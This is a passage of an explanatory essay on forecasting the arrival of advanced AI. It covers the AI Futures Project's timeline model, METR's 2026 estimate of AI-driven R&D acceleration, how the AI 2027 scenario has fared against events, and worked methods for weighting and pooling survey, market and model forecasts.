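Subtracting 1 leaves only the extra speed from AI. Kokotajlo assumed an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, which puts the automated coder 21 months after August 2026, in about May 2028. The table changes only today's uplift.

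| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff using its best internal model, autumn 2026 | 4 |

The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the last figure, which comes from informal polls and interviews and covers all of these employees' work, not just coding. So a method meant to avoid surveys relies on them for its most important input and has the same problems. Employees of an AI company may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. METR thinks non-response bias made its own study's estimate too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

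The other new method relates a leading company's revenue to the ability of its AI. It requires guessing how much revenue the company would have once it had automated coding, which nobody knows, and how fast revenue will grow. It uses a growth factor of five to seven a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold.

Each author then decides how much weight each method gets and adjusts the result. Brendan Halstead's model result was a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he thought too confident, so he published 60%. Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods gave nearly the same date, but this agreement is weaker evidence because he supplied the estimates for all three. The authors say they mostly avoided looking at results while choosing their numbers, but they admit that their existing views may have influenced them.

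### The November 2026 update

These forecasts lasted less than three months. In November METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. It found that the company's scores on a broad index of AI ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. A simple way to combine the two figures is:

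1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also estimates an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group responded by forecasting the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely only on its AIs than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

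| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of work that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. An automated coder should come no later, since a company that no longer needed human researchers presumably wouldn't need human programmers either. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030 before METR's report.

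The four methods are less independent than the table suggests, because they all draw on evidence from Anthropic. The 1.9 is also sensitive to choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. With 1.4, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at 1.3 instead of 1.7. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't do much to check the estimates.

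Even some people who expect very fast progress think the group has gone too far. The blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date dramatically. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi complains that forecasters reacted too late. Much of the news was already available, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report.

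### How *AI 2027* has been doing

The scenario's dates are unusually specific, which makes them easy to grade, but its authors never presented them as their median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that quick. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his colleagues' medians were later, so they expected progress somewhat slower than the scenario.

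Outsiders began grading the scenario within months. In August 2025, commenters in tdo's thread noted that it predicted a score of 85% on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of the month, when the best score was about 75%. One commenter read the model's faster curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes at the time. Both predictions were clearly wrong. The best SWE-bench score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, and the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026.

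*Checking in on AI-2027*, written that autumn, was more favorable. It judged that AI had essentially met every prediction for August by the end of September, about a month late, which is hard to reconcile with the SWE-bench score. A month is also a large delay so soon after publication. If four months of predicted progress took five, progress was at 80% of the scenario's speed, and the events it predicted for January 2027 would happen around June of that year.

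The scenario's authors have graded it themselves, and at first estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace it predicted. A critic pointed out that this estimate mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. Coding uplift, which matters more to the scenario, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. By August 2026 the authors' estimate had risen to 70–90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. They had dropped some expired predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They conceded that the scenario had been wrong about public interest in AI and about China merging its AI companies' projects by mid-2026.

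Then, in November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the scenario. Their assessment had changed from behind schedule to ahead of schedule in three months, mainly because they were looking at a different measure. The scenario has been useful for tracking progress, but a single percentage can't show whether it is coming true.

Its authors also have a record as individual forecasters. Among the 413 ranked participants in AI Digest's 2025 survey, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, according to the AI Futures Project. Those are good results, though the project named only staff who agreed to be named. Each man's worst forecast was on a benchmark where he overestimated progress.

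### A few people's assumptions and many people's

Every method in this comparison combines measurement with judgment, in different proportions.

| Method | What someone measured | What someone had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend | Success on software tasks | Target, success rate, which years to fit |
| Biological anchors | Computing prices and spending | How much computation training needs |
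| AI Futures model | Benchmarks, staff surveys, revenue | Level that counts as arrival, weight of each method, final adjustment |
| ESPAI | Nothing beyond the answers | Everything, separately for each respondent |

Comparing a model with a survey often means comparing a few people's stated assumptions with the unstated assumptions of thousands. The survey's size is an advantage because the oddities of individual respondents partly cancel out. The AI Futures forecasts come from a handful of colleagues who discuss their estimates with one another, and Kokotajlo says he chose one of his partly out of respect for other researchers' opinions, so their forecasts probably share some mistakes.

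The model's advantage is that readers can find and change an assumption they disagree with. For example, someone who thinks an automated coder needs an uplift of 100 instead of 20 can quickly calculate that this adds about a year to Kokotajlo's date. Readers can't adjust ESPAI's 2042 date for HLMI this way, because nobody knows what its respondents assumed.

Stated assumptions also make it easier to learn from a model's failures. Suppose that in August a reader was 80% confident in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which gave a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7, and 20% confident in a looser alternative, which gave a one-in-five chance. If METR's estimate is right, the reader should now be less than 45% confident in Kokotajlo's version. The authors have begun looking for the assumption that failed but haven't reached a firm conclusion.

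## How should a reader combine surveys with other evidence?

Someone who read only the AI Futures Project's latest update would expect machines to be able to do nearly all office work within a few years, while someone who read only LEAP would think this more likely to happen after 2050 than before. The two forecasts describe different events, make different assumptions and date from different months, so averaging their headline dates is meaningless.

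Combining surveys with other forecasts properly takes six steps: choosing one event and year, converting each forecast to that event and year, allowing for each forecast's age, setting weights, allowing for shared information, and pooling the results. The example here uses the end of 2040 and four sources: ESPAI, LEAP, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project's model.

### One event and one year

The same person's forecast can halve depending on which event the question asks about. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045, of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Linear interpolation gives about 64% by 2040. The post also gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than 3 years after it becomes that capable, and a 50% chance that it will take less than 10 years. If the two estimates are independent,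 the chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs by 2040 is about 30%.

This example uses LEAP's definition of AGI, which is a system on sale that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. We can therefore use LEAP's forecast without adjusting for a different definition, and we don't need to consider robots.

### Converting four forecasts to 2040

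The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's median expert gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen, the chance is 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050. Assuming a straight line between those years, and treating the panel's recognition of AGI as the same thing as its existence:

0.80 × [25% + (1/11 × 25%)] ≈ 22%

For ESPAI, Portfolio gives one point on the 2024 curve, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. The example takes the slope from the 2023 answers, which rose from 20% by 2031 to 50% by 2047, or just under two percentage points a year. That slope gives 46% by 2040. This is too low for LEAP's AGI because HLMI includes physical work. It is also too high because HLMI only has to be feasible and the question assumes undisturbed science. The example assumes that these errors cancel out.

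Metaculus's October 2026 forecast gives a 50% chance that the first general AI system, as Metaculus defines it, will arrive by November 2030, about four years away. Its older forecasts suggest how much later the 75% date might be. In December 2024 the 50% date was 7 years away and the 75% date 18 years away, and two months later they were 5 and 13 years away. Both times, the 75% date was about 2.6 times as far away as the 50% date. The same ratio would now put the 75% date in mid-2037, and a smooth curve with that shape gives an 81% chance of arrival by the end of 2040.

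The Metaculus system, though, would mostly have to pass tests rather than outperform professionals at their jobs. If we assume that LEAP's AGI arrives five years after it, the figure to use is the chance that the Metaculus system arrives by the end of 2035, which is 72%.

The model needs the most adjustment. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The chance that it has not arrived therefore halves over those five years, from 40% to 20%. If it keeps falling at that rate, the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 is about 83%. Adding the same five-year delay for work other than coding moves that 83% to the end of 2040. Halstead's forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance of a slowdown that lasts beyond 2040 would multiply by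 0.9, which gives 74%.

### Allowing for age

ESPAI's respondents answered in December 2024, and AI has progressed for almost two years since then. Between 2016 and 2024, the 50% date for HLMI moved earlier by 19 years, or about 2.4 years per year. If it has kept moving at that pace, it would now be about 2037, and the chance of HLMI by 2040 would be about 53%. LEAP's answers are half a year old, and the same adjustment raises its figure from 22% to 24%.

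A reader can adjust a survey's forecasts for news that has already arrived but that the respondents hadn't seen. This is consistent with the principle that a good forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable, because the adjustment doesn't try to predict future news. However, it is hard to know how much the respondents would have changed their minds.

Metaculus offers a check because its forecasters have answered the same question throughout. The chance they gave of a first general AI system by the end of 2040, calculated in the same way, rose from 72% in December 2024 to 81% in October 2026, which raised the odds by a factor of about 1.7. Raising ESPAI's odds by the same factor would move its figure from 46% to 59%. In July 2026, however, the Metaculus figure was still 72%, so the same adjustment would have left ESPAI at 46%. The 53% is a compromise between 46% and 59%, and nothing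 better is available until AI Impacts runs another survey.

The model's August forecast is only a few months old, but it also needs an update, because METR's November findings led the forecasters to expect much earlier dates. To account for this, the example halves the remaining doubt about the automated coder, which raises the final figure from 74% to 82%.

### Setting the weights

A source deserves more weight if it covers the event the reader cares about, has been accurate on similar questions, gives forecasters a reason to be accurate and draws on a good sample, but no source does well on all four.

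| Source | Match with the event | Record on similar questions | Reason to be accurate | Who answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Exact | Too low on AI benchmarks | Some questions resolve soon | Panel chosen by the organisers | 35% |
| ESPAI | Includes physical work | About right on pace in 2016, poor in 2022 | Same payment for any answer | Open rule, 10% response rate | 25% |
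| Metaculus | Easier target | AGI dates have moved by decades | Points, of little use for distant dates | Anyone who registers | 20% |
| AI Futures model | Coding, plus an assumed delay | Gave under 4% to the speed-up METR estimated in November | Public reputation | A few colleagues | 20% |

These weights are judgments, and another careful reader could easily give LEAP 25% and the model 30%. Writing the weights down before calculating the result makes it harder to adjust them until the answer looks right.

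Respondents' expertise should also match the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts named their three greatest concerns. But it ranked twentieth for severity, which experts rated only for risks within their own expertise.

### Sources that share information

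LEAP's panelists, Metaculus users and the AI Futures Project all follow METR's measurements, and all of them can read ESPAI. If several forecasts have errors of about the same size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then the average of *n* forecasts is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

Effective number of sources = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Four sources with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent sources (4 ÷ 2.8). A fifth source of the same kind would raise that to only 1.5, and even a thousand could not raise it above 1.7. A single source with information the others lack would therefore add more than any number of similar polls.

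Nobody has measured how strongly errors in AGI forecasts are correlated, so 0.6 is a guess, but the correlation makes a large difference to how much confidence the average deserves. After all the adjustments, the four figures are 24%, 53%, 72% and 82%, with a standard deviation of about 26 points. If their errors were independent, their average would typically differ by about 13 points from the probability that a perfectly informed forecaster would give. But errors that all four share don't add to the spread between them. With a correlation of 0.6, the spread reflects only 40% of the total variance, and the average would typically miss by about 34 points.

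For the same reason, close agreement can be misleading. Among the 241 language models that Kauk asked about extinction, newer ones agreed with one another more closely than older ones did. But if the errors of all 241 models had a pairwise correlation of 0.9, together they would count as only about 1.1 independent sources.

### Pooling, and what moves the answer

With the weights in the table, a linear pool gives:

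(0.35 × 24%) + (0.25 × 53%) + (0.20 × 72%) + (0.20 × 82%) ≈ 52%

The next table changes one choice at a time. Where one source gets half the weight, the other three share the rest equally.

| Choice | Chance of AGI by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|
| Main version | 52% |
| Log-odds pool instead of linear pool | 53% |
| Forgetting that LEAP's dates are conditional | 54% |
| No allowance for age | 48% |
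| A ten-year delay instead of five, for Metaculus and the model | 47% |
| ESPAI's full automation of labour (FAOL) instead of HLMI | 44% |
| Half the weight on LEAP | 47% |
| Half the weight on the model | 66% |

The weight given to the model affects the result most. Using FAOL instead of HLMI has the next largest effect. The FAOL figure for 2040 is about 19%, taken from the 2023 curve and adjusted first to the 2024 date and then for age. Adamczewski merges the two questions with equal weight, and doing the same would bring the pooled chance to 48%. The pooling formula hardly matters here because none of the four probabilities is close to 0% or 100%.

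Reporting only 52% would be misleading. It is more honest to say that the probability is about even, and between 44% and 66% on the choices tried here. That range still doesn't account for errors that all four sources share.

Readers who already have an opinion can include it as a fifth source. Suppose a reader would have said 20% before seeing any of these forecasts. If the four forecasts count as 1.4 independent sources and the reader's own view counts as one, the pool gets 59% of the weight and the combined estimate is about 39%. Treating the four as fully independent would give the pool 80% of the weight and raise the estimate to 46%. The reader has probably followed the same news as everyone else, so their opinion isn't fully independent either.

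### Weighting experts by a test

Organisers can weight experts by testing them instead of relying on judgment. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known method, the "classical model", in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts first answer perhaps ten seed questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

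If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. With *pᵢ* as these expected shares, *sᵢ* as the actual shares and *N* as the number of seed questions, Cooke measures the mismatch as:

Mismatch = 2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*)

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The table shows this score for three experts who each answer ten questions, with the true answers falling evenly above and below each expert's middle values.

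| True answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.68 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.000005 |

Calibration alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by a score for informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrow:

Weight = calibration × informativeness, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff

Calibration scores usually vary far more between experts than informativeness scores do, so a confident expert who is often wrong gets almost no weight. A few experts often get nearly all the weight.

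Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They took 33 studies, set the weights using 80% of the seed questions in each, and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

That is good evidence, but Cooke judges his own method by a score much like the one it uses to set weights. The gain also came from narrower ranges, and calibration on the held-out questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights. When Robert Clemen tested the method on earlier studies in 2008, he found no reliable advantage. Equal weights are hard to beat when there are few seed questions, because much of each expert's score is due to luck.

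ESPAI has too few questions per person for this. In 2023, each of the 39 narrow tasks got answers from about 250 of the 2,778 respondents, so the average respondent answered three or four. LEAP is better suited because it has a fixed panel.

Good seed questions for AI would cover more than benchmarks. Organisers could ask for METR's next time horizon, a laboratory's revenue next quarter, the price of a household robot that passes a set test, or the share of working hours in which people use AI. LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median is 10%, according to Portfolio. Organisers would need to ask about dates only months away to have the answers in time.

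Some existing questions also divide the experts sharply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. If mathematicians confirm the solution OpenAI announced in September, this alone would favour the first group over the second by at least 2.7 to 1.

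It is doubtful that skill on seed questions would carry over to forecasts of AGI. Earth scientists have accepted a similar extrapolation. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method to weight 22 specialists' forecasts of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2100. But their seed questions and forecasts concerned the same ice sheets and the same physics. A seed question about coding scores has little bearing on how far machines are from doing the rest of office work, and the evidence so far shows no link between accuracy on short-range AI questions and beliefs about HLMI or extinction. The best use of seed questions here may be to identify people who are badly overconfident.

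### Whom to defer to

Some readers would rather defer to one kind of source than weigh four. The best reason to rely on the largest group of experts is that it stops readers from choosing the experts they already agree with. ESPAI invites everyone who meets a published rule. Grace also argues that where no trustworthy model exists, many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. But a larger group removes only errors that its members don't share, and asking about occupations instead of tasks shifts the whole group's forecasts by decades.

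The reason to favor superforecasters is that only they have already shown, on scored questions, that their probabilities are reliable. AI researchers earn their reputations through research, which is a different skill from forecasting. But the superforecasters' record comes mostly from questions about the next year or two, and in 2022 they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the experts did. For AGI timelines, the choice between the two groups currently makes little difference, because LEAP's superforecasters and experts give nearly the same dates.

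Grace accepts that trustworthy quantitative models, where they exist, are better than survey guesses. Defenders of explicit models can add that readers can correct a stated assumption. But explicit models may not be trustworthy. METR's November estimate was well above what even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had predicted. Even a corrected model needs evidence that it is reliable before readers give it weight.

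A fourth group would act on none of these numbers. They can point out that nobody has a record on AGI, that small changes in wording move the answers by decades, and that a figure such as 52% makes a guess look like a measurement. The best reply is Grace's argument that every policy is a bet on the future anyway. The sceptics are right that nobody should choose differently at 52% than at 58%. But the four sources do rule out some positions, such as planning as if AGI before 2040 were practically impossible, since even the lowest forecast, LEAP's, gives it about one chance in four.

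Weighing several sources therefore seems better than deferring to one, mainly because a reader who relies on one source adopts all of its errors. The model deserves more weight for the next few years, where its measurements are close to the question, and less for 2040, where most of its answer depends on assumed delays.

### Decisions that depend on the spread

Many decisions depend on the chance that HLMI arrives early, which a median date doesn't give. Suppose a government needs five years to build an agency that can inspect powerful AI systems. If it starts at the end of 2026, the agency will be ready at the end of 2031. If it waits five years, it saves €1 billion but has no agency until the end of 2036. The government expects to lose €20 billion if HLMI arrives during those extra five years.

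Two advisers both give 2042 as the year by which HLMI is 50% likely to arrive. The first is 90% sure that it will arrive within four years of that date, and so gives only about a 2% chance that it will arrive between 2032 and 2036. The second uses ESPAI's much wider curve, which gives about 13% for the same years if its shape hasn't changed since 2023.

| Adviser | Chance of HLMI in 2032–36 | Expected loss from waiting | Saving from waiting | Better choice |
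|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | 2% | €0.4 billion | €1 billion | Wait |
| Wide forecast | 13% | €2.6 billion | €1 billion | Start now |

The advisers agree on the headline number but recommend opposite decisions. For a project that would lose its value once HLMI arrived, such as a training course whose benefits are spread over thirty years, the probabilities for later dates would matter too.

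An average forecast of how large AI's effects will be can also hide the chance of an extreme outcome. The mean forecast of LEAP's experts for 2040 is close to level 8, the level of electricity, but they also give an 11% chance to level 10, which the Forecasting Research Institute illustrates with the rise of humans. A planner who prepares only for effects as large as electricity's ignores the chance of this far larger change.

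Official reports tend to present such ranges without probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration before 2030 as all plausible. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may adopt rules that don't work if they act early and may leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. Leaving out probabilities is reasonable in a report for dozens of governments that disagree, but it doesn't help the government in the example, which needs to know whether the chance is nearer 2% or 13%.

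Probabilities are most useful when experts estimate them for each available policy, because readers can then compare the policies' expected effects. The 272 experts in the MIT and University of Queensland survey judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nothing changes, but only five if governments and companies take affordable precautions. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm.

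The survey's organisers warn against adding the risks together, because they overlap and may influence one another. Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent, but only 10% if they always happened together. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, says people would treat risks as high as the individual figures as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That comparison can justify demanding precautions, but engineers in those industries can base their estimates on long records of failures, and nobody has such a record for most of these AI risks.

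Even people who agree on the probabilities may want different policies. In the 2024 ESPAI, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI development went faster over the next five years, 29% preferred the current speed and 34% wanted it slower, according to Portfolio. They were less divided about AI safety research, with 72% in favour of more. More safety research appeals to people with very different forecasts because little is lost if the danger turns out to be small, and the research could matter a great deal if the danger is large.
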